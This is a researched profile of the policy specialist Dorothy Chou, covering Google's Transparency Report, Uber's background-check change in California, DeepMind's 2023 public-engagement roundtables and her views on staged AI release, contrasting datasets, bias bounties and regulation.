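# Dorothy Chou's work on policy and public engagement at Google DeepMind

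## Who is Dorothy Chou, and what posts has Chou held?

Dorothy Chou is a technology policy specialist who has worked for Google, Dropbox, Uber and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. At DeepMind she led public affairs, then policy and public engagement, and later a team called the Public Engagement Lab. In 2026 she became an adviser to DeepMind and chair of UCLPartners, a partnership that helps new treatments and technology reach patients in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). She has a bachelor's degree in international politics from Georgetown University and a master's in practical ethics from Oxford.

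DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 as an independent company, and Google bought it in 2014. According to its website, Google DeepMind combines that company with Google Brain, previously a separate research team within Google. Chou's work there has been described using similar-sounding terms. Public affairs is a company's dealings with governments, the press and civil society. Public engagement is any organised exchange between an institution and the public, including exhibitions and consultations. Public participation is a narrower term for engagement in which people outside the institution can influence its decisions.

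Chou describes her job as translation. In Tech'ed Up's *AI Deep Dive*, a podcast interview from early 2023, she said that policy and public affairs people, on a good day, explain the public interest to the company and help policymakers and the public make the technology work for them.

Much of the evidence for Chou's career comes from short speaker biographies, which speakers usually supply themselves. These are reliable enough for job titles but less reliable on who achieved what. The two achievements they mention most, at Google and at Uber, can be checked against other documents.

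### Google and the Transparency Report

Chou worked at Google for about seven years, in California and in Washington. Her work there covered China, free expression, child safety, government surveillance, consumer privacy and information security, according to New America, a Washington think tank where she was an adjunct fellow. The biographies don't give the years, but Niki Christoff, the host of Tech'ed Up and a colleague at both Google and Uber, recalled first meeting Chou sixteen years before their interview, which would put her time at Google at roughly 2007 to 2014.

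The best-known work of those years is Google's Transparency Report. A transparency report is a company's regular account of government demands for user data or for the removal of content. Google began publishing figures on these demands in April 2010 through an online tool named Government Requests. In Google's launch post (2010), David Drummond, then the chief legal officer, said Google would count the requests government agencies had sent over six months, break them down by country, and update the figures twice a year. The first batch covered July to December 2009. Google also gave the number of removal requests it had not complied with, but it could not yet do the same for user data requests.

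Google introduced the name "Transparency Report" that September, when Drummond announced a second tool in *Tools to visualize access to information* (2010). The tool graphed traffic to Google's services in each country, on a scale from 0 to 100, so that readers could see when a service became unavailable. For example, the line for YouTube in Iran had been flat since 12 June 2009, the day of the disputed presidential election.

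Later releases added data that the first had left out. Braithwaite (2011), in *Updated and more detailed Transparency Report*, added the share of user-data requests that Google had granted in whole or in part. Chou (2011), in *More data, more transparency around government requests*, added the number of accounts the requests covered, since a single request can cover many. The June 2012 release separated requests by legal basis, and Chou (2012), in *More transparency into government requests*, reported that Google had complied with 65 percent of court orders to remove content and 47 percent of less formal requests. She also explained that the government figures came out only every six months, while the traffic graphs updated almost at once, because people had to compile the government figures by hand.

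The sixth release, in November 2012, shows the finished form. According to Chou's *Government requests on the rise* (2012), governments made 20,938 requests for user data in the first half of that year, covering 34,614 accounts. They also made 1,791 requests to remove content, covering 17,746 items. Because the release counted accounts and items as well as requests, readers could see that the average data request covered fewer than two accounts, while the average removal request covered about ten items.

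Readers can use figures like these to see which countries make the most requests, whether requests to Google are increasing, and how often it complies. Google also published notes on individual cases. In June 2012 Chou described a Spanish regulator's request to remove 270 search results that linked to blogs and newspaper articles about public figures, including mayors and prosecutors, and a Polish public institution's request to remove links to a site that criticised it. Google refused both. Chou also spoke about the report at the University of Pennsylvania, apparently in spring 2013. According to Diamond's account of the event in *Internet Censorship, Surveillance, and Corporate Transparency*, another speaker, the Brazilian law professor Ronaldo Lemos, said that Google's figures had been essential in winning support from broadcasters and telecoms companies for the Marco Civil, a proposed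 Brazilian law on internet rights.

The report's main weakness is one Chou named at the same event, when she called the report a "numerator without a denominator". Google could count the demands it received but did not know how many went to other companies, so in the November 2012 post she called the data "only an isolated sliver". The count also lacks a second denominator, the number of users. Google was growing quickly in those years, and the police had more accounts to ask about. Chou's reading of the 2012 figures, that government surveillance was rising, may well have been right, but the count alone cannot establish it.

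Low numbers can mislead too. Just after the launch, Google told the campaign group Privacy International that a state in control of its country's internet access can block or collect data at the provider without sending Google a request, as reported in *An interview with Google on government access to personal information*. For China, the obvious example, Human Rights First's *Beyond the Numbers* pointed out that the figures for late 2011 contained no documented removal request from any government body. Informal pressure also leaves little to count. At the Pennsylvania event, the researcher Gregory Asmolov described Russia's security service telephoning the head of a social network to ask for the removal of posts. The United States total of 6,321 data requests in the second half of 2011 was also incomplete. ACLU's *More Transparency Needed For Government's Use of National Security Powers*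 drew attention to Google's warning that the statistics left out some categories of government request.

It is less clear how much of the report was Chou's work, because later sources give her more credit. While she was at Dropbox, New America wrote that she "helped launch and develop" it. When she was at Uber, the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) wrote on its speaker page, *Dorothy Chou*, that she had "developed the first Transparency Report". Announcing her appointment, UCLPartners (2026) wrote that she "created" it, as did the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), whose advisory board she joined in April 2026.

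Google's posts fit the oldest wording best. Drummond signed both of the 2010 launch posts, and neither mentions Chou. Matt Braithwaite, who signed the June 2011 update, belonged to a group called Transparency Engineering, so engineers clearly had a large part in building the report. Chou's name appears on the October 2011 post, with the title of senior policy analyst, and on both 2012 releases. Her absence from the launch posts doesn't rule out a founding role, since senior executives often announce what junior staff have made. Diamond writes that the report began as a "20% project", a side project on which Google let employees spend a fifth of their time, but doesn't say whose project it was. The posts therefore document Chou developing the report and speaking for it from late 2011, while the evidence for her part in the launch comes only from the biographies.

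In November 2012, Chou named four other companies that had begun to publish their own figures: Dropbox, LinkedIn, Sonic.net and Twitter. According to her biographies, the number had grown to more than 60 during her time at Uber and nearly 90 by 2026.

### Dropbox, Uber and the California drivers

Chou next worked at Dropbox, the file-storage company. New America describes her as a communications lead there, responsible for strategy and outreach on corporate and policy issues. According to later biographies, she led corporate communications. She then joined Uber, the ride-hailing company, as head of public policy for consumer protection, safety and self-driving.

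Chou's biographies single out her work at Uber concerning people with criminal records. She "started a campaign with civil rights activists on criminal justice reform", according to *Dorothy Chou* (2023), a speaker biography, and about 7,000 people who had been unable to drive for Uber became drivers as a result. The biography doesn't give a place or year, but the description matches a change Uber made in California in January 2016.

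California's voters passed Proposition 47 in November 2014. It reduced certain non-violent felonies to misdemeanors, a less serious class of crime, and let people with old convictions apply to have them reduced. Uber then changed its driver screening to match. Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *Uber Loosens Background Check Policy For California Drivers* that the company would stop rejecting applicants over offenses such as petty theft and check fraud. It would also tell applicants when it had rejected them because of a felony conviction, and point them to the steps for reducing it under the new law. Convictions for violent, sexual or driving offenses, whether felonies or misdemeanors, would still disqualify a driver.

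Uber presented the change as a matter of social justice and denied that it was trying to expand its workforce, Carrier Management (2016) reported. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, said that voters wanted people with low-level, non-violent offenses to have another chance, and that an app can monitor safety before, during and after a ride more effectively than criminal records alone. At the time, the district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles were suing Uber over its background checks, which they said were so weak that registered sex offenders and a convicted murderer had passed them.

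The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for low-paid workers, had a different complaint. In *On Uber's New Background Check Policy*, its director, Owens, granted that parts of the policy improved on the old one but concluded that Uber "cannot have it both ways". At the time, Uber was in federal court, in *Gillette v. Uber Technologies*, fighting to deny its drivers the protections that consumer law gives anyone who undergoes a criminal background check for a job. Uber also had not said whether it would recognise its drivers' right to enforce civil rights protections against unfair checks.

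Uber's change widened the group of people it would accept, but Owens was asking what people can do after Uber turns them down. She wanted them to have enforceable rights, while the new policy offered an explanation and some advice. The change helped someone with an old conviction for petty theft regardless of how the court case ended, but it did very little for someone Uber rejected because of an error in a background check.

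Uber's count of the people who benefited is less than half the one in Chou's biography. *Ingrid's story*, Uber's profile of a Los Angeles driver, puts the number of new drivers at more than 3,300. The undated page describes the change as recent, so the total could have kept climbing and both figures could be right. The larger figure might also include other states. No published breakdown explains the difference, and "about 7,000" has become "over 7,000" in the HRDAG biography. The 3,300 figure is safer because Uber, which held the records, published it close to the event.

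The claim that Chou started the campaign comes only from the biographies. Her job title also links her to the change, since it covered consumer protection and safety, and Christoff confirms that both Christoff and Chou worked on Uber's policy and communications teams. Sullivan spoke for Uber in the press, and neither Kokalitcheva nor Owens mentions Chou. As a policy head, she could quite plausibly have organised the outreach to civil rights groups while Sullivan, a security executive, made the announcement.

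### DeepMind and UCLPartners

Chou moved to DeepMind in about 2017. This date is inferred from Foresight Institute's *Dorothy Chou On How tech can earn public trust*, which introduced her in mid-2026 as having run the laboratory's Public Engagement Lab for nine years. Existential Hope's *How tech can earn public trust* gives the same figure, but it is the newsletter for the same podcast episode, so it isn't independent evidence.

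Nine years matches Chou's whole time at DeepMind but, judging by her titles, not her time at the Lab. In 2023 she was Head of Public Affairs, according to both her speaker biography and Tech'ed Up, where she mentioned that DeepMind had begun hosting roundtables with different industries. By spring 2024 she was leading "Policy & Public Engagement", according to The AI Summit London's *Dorothy Chou*. Neither biography mentions a Lab. SXSW London's *Dorothy Chou* (2025) lists her as Director of Public Engagement and says she leads a Public Engagement Lab that works to envision what futures with AI could look like. The Lab may have existed for a while before a conference biography mentioned it. But for at least part of those nine years Chou was running public affairs, a job with a different purpose, which Foresight's sentence does not distinguish from her work at the Lab.

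By 2025 her title also no longer included the word "policy". Tom Lue, vice president of frontier AI global affairs, oversees public policy at DeepMind along with the legal and frontier safety teams, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*. Owen Larter's title in June 2026 put him in charge of frontier policy and public affairs, according to *Governing the Frontier with Owen Larter of Google DeepMind* (Frazier and Larter, 2026). These arrangements may have changed since then, as DIGITIMES reported in late August that Google was about to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to Google's global affairs organisation (*Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*, 2026).

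Chou stepped down as Director of Public Engagement in the first half of 2026. On 11 February, UCLPartners still described her as "currently" holding the post. By June, its staff page, *Dorothy Chou*, listed her as a strategic adviser to Google DeepMind and "formerly" the director. Some biographies are out of date, including HRDAG's, which still lists her as leading the Lab.

In February, UCLPartners announced that Chou would become its chair at the end of that month. She took over from an interim chair, Shane DeGaris, who runs the Barts Health group of London hospitals. The chair leads the partnership's strategy and its relations with hospitals, universities and health technology companies. Chou said she wanted to rethink how innovation reaches frontline care, with systems that work in practice and last. She was still a director at Google DeepMind when she took the post and has continued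 to advise the laboratory since, so she chairs a body that brings new technology into the NHS while working for a company that develops it. UCLPartners presented her technology background as a strength and did not say in its announcement how it would handle a conflict between the two roles.

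## How did DeepMind consult people outside the company?

While Chou led public affairs, DeepMind held two expert discussions with the Aspen Institute in 2022 and nine more events with other organisations in 2023. Most were roundtables, discussions among invited experts, advocates and affected groups.

There is little record of Chou's own part in these consultations. Eimear Nolan and Rachel Foley, both policy and public engagement managers at DeepMind, wrote the summary report on the 2023 series. They thank Chou in the acknowledgements, among seven people who apparently helped with editing. Their job titles match the team Chou was leading by spring 2024, so she probably oversaw the series, but Nolan and Foley don't describe what she did.

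### The Aspen discussions

In late 2022, DeepMind and the Aspen Institute, a Washington non-profit that organises discussions on public policy, brought together two groups of experts online to discuss how to build and distribute AI so that the outcomes are equitable. The press release for their report, the Aspen Institute's *Leading technology companies, policy organizations, & universities call for AI technologies* (2023), lists participants from DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Salesforce, and from universities including Georgetown, Cornell and Oxford. The American Civil Liberties Union, the American Association of People with Disabilities and the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation, also took part.

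The groups discussed what equitable AI means, who has access to it, what incentives companies face, and what education and law can do. *A Blueprint for Equitable AI*, published on 8 February 2023, reports that they agreed members of marginalised communities should help define equitable AI and tell developers directly what they want from it, without being overburdened or treated as tokens. They also thought the public first needs a basic understanding of AI, which schools, free online courses and town halls could provide. They doubted that any single company or government could fix the unfairness people fear from AI, because much of it comes from long-standing exclusion.

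The panel's members did not settle on a definition of equitable AI, and they disagreed about whether a single definition would be desirable. They also advised that marginalised communities should help define the term, which would make a panel made up largely of companies, universities and policy organisations the wrong body to complete the definition.

The discussions started from a premise set out in the report's introduction, where the Aspen Institute and DeepMind ruled out pausing AI development until every concern had been dealt with. They argued that no society has survived without progress. That is a weak argument, since pausing one technology would not end progress. Because a pause was ruled out, the report discussed how to build AI fairly but not whether to delay some of it.

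### Nine events in 2023

DeepMind presented the next series as a continuation of the Aspen work. Google DeepMind's *Genesis of the Project*, a draft page that still contains placeholder text, gives a practical reason for the series. Policymakers often ask the company for advice, sometimes on matters it knows less well, such as how AI will affect jobs or historically excluded groups.

In Google DeepMind's summary report, *The Changing Landscape of AI*, Nolan and Foley count nine roundtables and write that each led to a written report. Both statements are slightly imprecise, because the events and their outputs varied. According to a footnote in a later chapter, *What We Learned*, one of the nine was a workshop to which DeepMind contributed and another was an exhibition it sponsored.

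| Partner | Subject | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Central Saint Martins, a London art school | Imagined futures with AI | An exhibition, April 2023 |
| Royal Society of Arts (RSA), a British charity | Lifelong learning | Three articles on a discussion held in May 2023 |
| Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton | AI policy and governance | Recommendations to a US government agency and, later, to the United Nations |
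| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Risks from the most advanced AI | A report, October 2023 |
| Claypool Consulting | Employment of disabled people | A report, September 2023 |
| British Science Association | AI in scientific research | A report |
| Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute | Fair access to data and its governance | A report, apparently still to come when DeepMind published its list |
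| Gro Intelligence, an agricultural data company | Food security | A report |
| Brookings Institution | Global governance of AI | A workshop that included a paper on international institutions |

DeepMind looked for partners with expertise in a subject and contacts among people who work in it. The partners then led the design of the discussions, according to Google DeepMind's *Programme Background & Process*. Discussions across the series addressed how to build AI, where to use it, how to govern it, and who should be accountable for its use.

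Nolan and Foley give no rules for choosing participants, but the published names suggest that partners invited people they already knew. The RSA's *AI and the Future of Learning*, for example, thanks four winners of the RSA's student design awards. Inviting known contacts is a quick way to find knowledgeable people, but it tends to miss people outside the partner's network.

The Georgetown roundtable, held online in July 2023, had ten participants. PNNL's *Exploring Risks at the AI Research Frontier* (2023), an article from an American government laboratory whose chief AI scientist took part, names all of them. Six of the participants came from the hosts, three from DeepMind and three from the Georgetown centre, known as CSET. The others included a Microsoft security researcher and a member of ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. CSET lists Lucy Lim of DeepMind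 as one of the resulting report's four authors.

DeepMind also shaped the content of that discussion. DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick presented five ways developers were extending AI systems, such as giving them larger memories and letting them use other software. The same five appear in the summary of the final report, CSET's *Skating to Where the Puck is Going*.

Even so, some of the conclusions would constrain DeepMind. Several participants thought the existing arrangement left too much of the responsibility for managing risk to industry. CSET's executive summary proposes that governments encourage, or perhaps require, companies to test their systems and report dangerous capabilities. But it also proposes reducing the liability of companies that disclose problems responsibly.

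The RSA discussion was framed more narrowly. The organisers structured it around nine questions, all of which refer to personalised learning through AI as "this ambition" (Tombazzi and Lai, 2023, *The shifting landscape of learning and AI*). Most are about what might help or hinder it, though two are about how it could affect equity and the lasting impact of education. One also covers where people should avoid adopting AI. Participants questioned whether "personalisation" describes what education is for, and said that educators still need to agree on whether it works.

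### Model Machines

The least conventional of the nine events was an exhibition with Central Saint Martins. Students on the Material Futures master's course had nine weeks to research an AI concept of their choice and build a prototype, working with DeepMind researchers. The Lethaby Gallery in London showed twelve of their projects until 20 April 2023.

One pair of students proposed an AI system that designs and 3D-prints simple artificial limbs in war zones from phone scans. Another pair designed a device that would record a woman's menopause symptoms and store the data in a "pearl" she could pass on to her daughter. Google DeepMind's *Model Machines* also mentions a tree-to-human translator and an AI confessional booth.

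In interviews for *In AI we trust* (Cooper, 2023), the students raised practical concerns about their own designs. The limb designers worried about the privacy of medical scans and about bias against some patients, and said not everyone would trust a robot to supply a prosthesis. The designers of a device for social phobias restricted who could download a user's brain data. They also warned that people who rely too much on tools such as ChatGPT could lose some of their creativity.

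DeepMind concluded from the exhibition that designers should help develop AI and that familiar images of AI, such as glowing blue brains, affect how much people trust it. The second lesson is about communication. The students had real freedom in what they imagined, but the college presented their projects as contributions to fair and sustainable futures, and one pair told Cooper that the sooner AI had a positive, approachable image, the better. An exhibition on those terms can show what young designers hope for, but it is less likely to reveal which uses of AI they would refuse.

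### The disability roundtable

DeepMind worked with Henry Claypool, a consultant with more than 25 years' experience in American disability policy, on a roundtable about disability and work. Nine people joined an online meeting, including Maria Town, who heads the American Association of People with Disabilities; Jutta Treviranus, who founded a research centre on inclusive design; and two lawyers from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. This roundtable is the easiest to follow because its report names everyone who took part.

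None of the nine people worked for DeepMind, and *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Employment Outcomes for People with Disabilities* (Claypool, 2023) does not explain how Claypool chose them. He was a fellow at the Center for Democracy & Technology and a consultant to Town's association, and three of the nine came from those two organisations. Two others ran Inclusively and OurAbility, companies whose products the report cites as promising examples.

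DeepMind often gave participants background reading. The disability section of its *Reading List* includes research on language models' bias against disabled people and a critique of hiring algorithms from the Center for Democracy & Technology. The list also includes *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper that criticizes the kind of model DeepMind builds.

Claypool's report starts with obstacles to employment that have little to do with AI. In June 2023, 40 percent of disabled Americans aged 16 to 64 were in the labour force, compared with nearly 78 percent of other Americans. Some disabled people cannot get to work because public transport is inaccessible. Others face a "benefits cliff", where earning more means losing government income or health insurance they depend on.

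The report proposes tools that could help within those limits. One would gather information about which workplaces and cities are accessible, so that people know where to apply. Another would help disabled employees request the changes they need to their job or workplace, known as accommodations, with less of the usual back and forth between them and personnel staff.

The accommodations tool shows why the group wanted disabled people involved throughout development. To request an accommodation, an employee may have to disclose a disability, and a badly designed tool could reveal it to colleagues or to the company that built the software. Claypool raises a similar worry about systems that detect burnout, which an employer could use to find and punish dissatisfied staff.

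He therefore recommends that companies and funders hire disabled people onto development teams and pay for training that brings them into AI policy jobs. He also recommends paying marginalised people for the time they spend giving feedback and covering costs such as transport and childcare. He ends with seven questions for developers, starting with why they are building the tool at all.

Claypool addresses the recommendations to businesses and philanthropies in general and asks nothing specific of DeepMind. He takes sole responsibility for how the report presents the group's ideas.

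### What the organisers learned

Participants at several roundtables warned against applying AI to institutions that already work badly. Nolan and Foley report in Google DeepMind's *Opportunities & Risks* that teachers feared automated marking would reproduce old biases and hurt students' chances of getting into university. But one participant at the food security roundtable said that small farmers in India miss out on subsidies because they cannot read the long legal forms, and suggested that AI could help them apply.

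Three findings seem to have surprised the organisers, judging by the conclusion Google DeepMind published. People in some parts of the world worry more about losing jobs to AI than about its safety. Groups that participants in Western debates see as likely to lose out are often hopeful and excited about AI. And some people have good reasons to keep their data out of AI systems.

The last finding is the most awkward for an AI company, because developers often try to fix a biased system by collecting more data from the groups it serves badly. If people in those groups would rather not supply it, the developer has to either accept a less accurate system for them or override their wishes.

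In Google DeepMind's *Pathways & Ideas*, Nolan and Foley also drew up principles for future consultations. The people a system will affect most should have a say in its development, so a company making a classroom tool should consult students, parents and teachers. Organisers should include people skilled at thinking about long-term consequences. Governments should allow "sandboxes", which are controlled trials of a technology before general use.

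They were fairly open about what had gone wrong. Using a different partner each time brought in more expertise but made the results harder to compare. Generative AI, which produces text and images, took up much of the discussion because it was in the news. Participants agreed more easily about present problems than about future ones, and some proposed new ways of governing AI without explaining how to put them in place.

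### Did the consultations change anything?

The usual criticism of corporate participation is that companies listen to people but let them decide nothing. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Mona Sloane and co-authors, makes this criticism and warns of "participation-washing". It distinguishes brief consultations, in which a company collects opinions and moves on, from participation as justice, which depends on lasting relationships and a real share of power. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes a similar range in how organisations handle data, from telling people what is happening to their data to letting them make the decisions themselves.

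DeepMind's roundtables fell well short of letting outsiders make decisions. Nolan and Foley name no model, product or internal policy that DeepMind changed because of a roundtable. The outcomes they stress are new contacts among participants, some of whom were exploring joint projects, and plans for more discussions and working groups. The available evidence shows that the series was public engagement, but not that it was public participation in the stricter sense of giving outsiders influence over the company's decisions.

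In DeepMind's defence, it called the series "policy discovery" and said the summary was meant to help policymakers shape regulation. Some of the work reached that audience. The Princeton group sent its recommendations on testing AI systems, and on outside access to them, to the US agency that was gathering views on AI accountability. But DeepMind made no commitment to follow the advice it was helping to assemble for the governments that would regulate it.

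Parthasarathy and Katzman (2024) argue in *Bringing Communities In, Achieving AI for All* that AI designers should form partnerships with marginalised communities, learn what those communities need from the technology, and then build it. The disability roundtable produced a list of useful tools, but neither Claypool nor DeepMind reported that anyone went on to build one.

It is hard to tell whether the Public Engagement Lab took this work further. Chou's biographies for SXSW London and Foresight Institute don't name any of the Lab's projects. Of the 2023 events, Model Machines comes closest to the Lab's stated purpose of envisioning futures with AI.

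The organisers responded to demands for more participation by calling it "crucial, albeit hard to do at scale". People deserve recognition and payment for their contributions, and Nolan and Foley did not claim to know how to provide both to very large numbers of people.

In 2023 Anthropic, a rival AI company, worked with a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot's behaviour and vote on one another's proposals. It then trained an experimental model on the rules that had broad support. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic's staff designed the process, edited the proposals and decided what to adopt, but the public's contribution can be traced to a particular rule in a product that people used.

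Online voting of this kind reaches many people cheaply, while a roundtable reaches fewer but gives them more room to explain themselves. The difficulty of scale explains why DeepMind heard from so few people, but not why they had no decision to make, since a small group can still share power. DeepMind could have published a reply to each of Claypool's recommendations, saying which it accepted and why, or let his nine participants pick one tool for its engineers to build.

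## What does Chou argue about participation, trust and regulation?

Chou gave the fullest account of her views in the Tech'ed Up interview in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. She argued that people should have a say in how AI enters their lives, and that companies can't leave the consequences to governments. She discussed public trust again in a 2026 podcast.

### Release in stages

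In 2023 Chou thought a company should not use the whole public to test an unfinished system. She raised the objection that developers can't tell whether a system works until people use it, and answered that there are many stages between keeping a system inside the company and opening it to everyone. A company can try it on a varied group of people, fix what fails for some of them, and then let more people in. She thought tools like ChatGPT could make a big difference to children with dyslexia, for instance, but doubted that everybody should have had access straight away.

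Her caution was about unfinished products, not openness in general. She was proud that DeepMind had released AlphaFold's predicted structures for 200 million proteins at once, when determining a single structure used to take four or five years of a PhD. AlphaFold's errors reach biologists, who can check a doubtful prediction in the laboratory, but many people take a chatbot's answer as fact. Chou's mother, a scientist, had tried ChatGPT the night before the interview and complained that it gave no citations.

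Testing improves a product, but it doesn't show whether people want it. Chou said that AI needs a "public mandate" and that companies should talk to the industries they expect to disrupt. She gave Uber as an example of what to avoid, and wondered whether it could have worked with the transport sector.

The Uber case is harder than that exchange suggests, because the transport sector included taxi companies, which had good reason to keep Uber out. A partnership with them might have done little for passengers or for people who wanted to drive. Somebody has to decide between such groups, and Chou thought it should be elected government. She told Tech'ed Up that technology companies had historically overlooked elected government, even though it is "literally your biggest user signal".

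That is a clever way to interest engineers in government, but it understates what governments do. A company can weigh a user signal against other signals, but it has to obey a law. Voters also choose a government on dozens of issues at once, so an election reveals little about what they want from chatbots. Chou did not think elections were enough. She said that people used to work out changes like this through unions and the news media, which had declined or changed, and that someone needed to rebuild those public spaces. She admitted that technology companies had not figured out how to do public participation well.

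A mandate also means little unless the public can withhold it. Chou doubted that any policymaker would choose to do without AI while other countries adopted it. She was probably right about permanent bans. But at the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a temporary halt to ChatGPT's processing of Italians' data, and OpenAI took the service offline there for about four weeks. OpenAI restored it with clearer privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The authority could keep the halt in place until OpenAI met its conditions, and nobody at DeepMind's roundtables had that kind of power.

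Google has only partly followed Chou's advice in its own releases. On 21 March 2023 it opened its chatbot Bard, which it called an experiment, to people in the United States and Britain through a waiting list. This was one of Chou's middle stages, but it lasted less than two months. By mid-May Google had dropped the waiting list and was offering Bard in more than 180 countries and territories.

DeepMind did not build Bard and had kept its own chatbot, Sparrow, as a research project. But after the merger with Google Brain that April, Google DeepMind was responsible for the models behind Google's chatbots. It held back the largest of its first Gemini models for about two months, until February 2024, while outsiders helped test it. That month, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, about three weeks after introducing the feature, because users had found that Gemini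 drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian. The fault came from an effort to show a range of people, and testing with a wider group might well have caught it.

### Contrasting datasets

Chou also wanted more people to help make the data that AI learns from. She said companies often treat a product that works for most people as good enough for everyone, and that the same people are left out every time. She thought this undercut DeepMind's goal of building artificial general intelligence, because a system that doesn't work for people at the margins isn't general.

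Her example was the Obsidian Collection, a Chicago organisation that digitises Black archives. The woman who runs it grew up in a predominantly Black community. She once asked her son to look up an incident from her childhood on Google, and he found nothing. When she did find records of events, she increasingly noticed that people from outside the community had narrated them.

The organisation therefore helps Black communities label their own data as well as digitise it. Developers can use these labels to teach a system what an image or document shows. If an outsider captions a photograph of a protest as a riot, a system trained on that caption may learn to do the same.

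Chou thought developers could never make their data represent everyone by adding more archives, partly because society's ethical standards keep changing. She proposed starting with a reference dataset, then training the model on "contrasting data sets" that fill the gaps, and continuing to retrain it. She compared this with growing up, when a child learns one view of the world at home and later meets people who hold others.

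A study by Google DeepMind researchers and others gives this idea some support. In *No Filter* (2024), Pouget and colleagues compared models that match images with text, some trained on English captions alone and others on captions in many languages. The English-only models did worse on photographs from poorer households and on tests of cultural knowledge, but better on the standard tests, which rely heavily on Western images. Training a model on the worldwide data first and then on English data improved its cultural knowledge without lowering its scores on the standard tests.

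So adding a different body of data changed what the models could do, as Chou expected. The study also helps explain why companies accept "good enough," because a developer who looked only at the standard tests would have picked the English-only model. But the researchers used enormous collections of images, so their result is weak evidence about whether a small archive like the Obsidian Collection's could have the same effect.

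History poses a further difficulty because two communities may describe the same event in ways that cannot both be right, whereas a photograph of a stove in a poor household has a correct label. Training a model on both accounts does not settle which one it should give. Chou's mother had noticed that ChatGPT answered differently in Chinese, and guessed that it had learned from a different body of text. Someone at the company has to decide how a model should handle such disagreements, and the people who supplied an archive may have no part in that decision. Chou asked who gets paid for this work but had no answer.

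### Markets, norms and laws

In the same interview, Chou said companies and governments should work on regulation together, starting from shared goals. She wanted AI that generates text and images to be accurate, fair, as harmless as possible, and "grounded", which roughly means that its answers rest on sources. She drew on the ideas of the American law professor Lawrence Lessig to explain how to achieve this.

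In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lessig described four forces that constrain what people do. Smoking is one of his examples. The law forbids selling cigarettes to children, social norms stop a guest from lighting up at dinner, and the market sets the price. The fourth force is architecture, or how things are built, so a cigarette with more nicotine is harder to give up. On the internet the architecture is largely software, and Lessig worried that programmers could restrict people's behaviour without anyone having voted on it.

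Chou named markets, norms and laws as the main forces. Investors could set conditions for the companies they fund, companies could adopt principles for release, and scientific conferences could reject papers that rely on badly biased datasets. Laws would then spread the behaviour that worked.

Chou left out architecture, although much of her interview is about it. Choosing a model's training data, deciding who can use it and programming it to refuse certain requests are all architectural decisions. The omission matters because architecture is the force an AI company controls most directly. A developer can change how a chatbot treats millions of people overnight, long before norms or laws can respond.

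### Paying people to find bias

Chou's most concrete proposal was that AI companies pay people to find bias and other faults, as "bug bounty" programmes do in computer security. In a bug bounty, a company invites outside hackers to look for weaknesses in its software and pays those who report one privately, so that it can fix the weakness before criminals use it. The Pentagon has also run such a programme.

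Twitter had already tried this in 2021, with a contest for outsiders to find bias in the software that cropped users' photographs. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered pictures of faces and showed that the software favoured those he had made slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned. Twitter paid him $3,500.

Google adopted the idea of bounties but largely left out bias. In October 2023 it extended its existing rewards to cover attacks on generative AI, such as hidden instructions that hijack a chatbot or tricks that extract private training data. It excluded false or offensive content that users get a chatbot to produce in their own sessions, and sent those complaints to a separate reporting channel. A separate AI bounty programme, started in October 2025, also excluded content problems, which would include most biased answers.

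One practical reason for the narrower scope is that bias is harder to define and fix than a security flaw. Security researchers can usually agree that a stranger shouldn't be able to read someone's email, and engineers can often fix the flaw that allows it. But people disagree about what a fair answer looks like, and one biased answer may reflect a pattern across the whole model that no single repair will remove. Twitter dealt with this by publishing a scoring guide in advance. Google could do the same for particular harms, such as by paying for proof that a tool ranks identical job applications differently when only the name changes.

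### Rules that last

Chou distinguished sectoral rules, which cover one field such as medicine or banking, from horizontal rules, which cover a technology wherever people use it. The United States mostly regulated the internet by sector. Chou thought AI needed both kinds of rules because it spreads without anyone having to build new networks and can entrench or upset existing power.

She also told Tech'ed Up that one of her biggest fears was that lawmakers would write laws so specific to current technology that they would be obsolete by the time they took effect. The European Union's AI Act, the best-known law regulating AI across sectors, came close to having this problem. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI mainly by its use, with strict rules for uses such as hiring and marking exams. A model with many uses fits badly into that scheme, and ChatGPT was released while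 legislators were still negotiating the law.

EU lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models before passing the AI Act in 2024. Since August 2025, companies that release such models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data, and the Act let the Commission start fining them a year later. The makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A fixed number is the kind of detail Chou worried about, since developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing. However, the Commission can change the number without a new law.

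The Act's history therefore supports Chou's fear about drafting, but that fear is a weaker argument against detailed rules, because lawmakers can write a specific rule and let a regulator update it. A law made only of broad principles would go out of date more slowly, but it would give companies more room to decide what it requires of them.

### Scientists and Rawls

Chou's broadest claim was that scientists and companies now share moral responsibility with governments. She contrasted this with a view she attributed to the political philosopher John Rawls, that scientists should keep innovating, companies should support them, and governments should regulate the results. She said most American systems are based on his *A Theory of Justice*.

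This is a poor summary of the book. Rawls published it in 1971, long after Americans had set up most of their institutions. He wrote about the principles that should govern a society's main institutions and gave no such instructions to scientists. Chou may have had in mind a later essay, "The Basic Structure as Subject", in which Rawls did describe a division of labour. He argued that if a society's institutions keep its background conditions fair, individuals and associations can pursue their own aims within the rules.

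But the arrangement depends on those institutions working. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argued that everyone has a natural duty to help bring about just arrangements that don't yet exist, at least when the burden on them is not too great. On his account, an AI researcher who sees a danger that no regulator understands has some duty to help build an institution that can deal with it. This is close to what Chou was asking for, so she could have cited Rawls in support.

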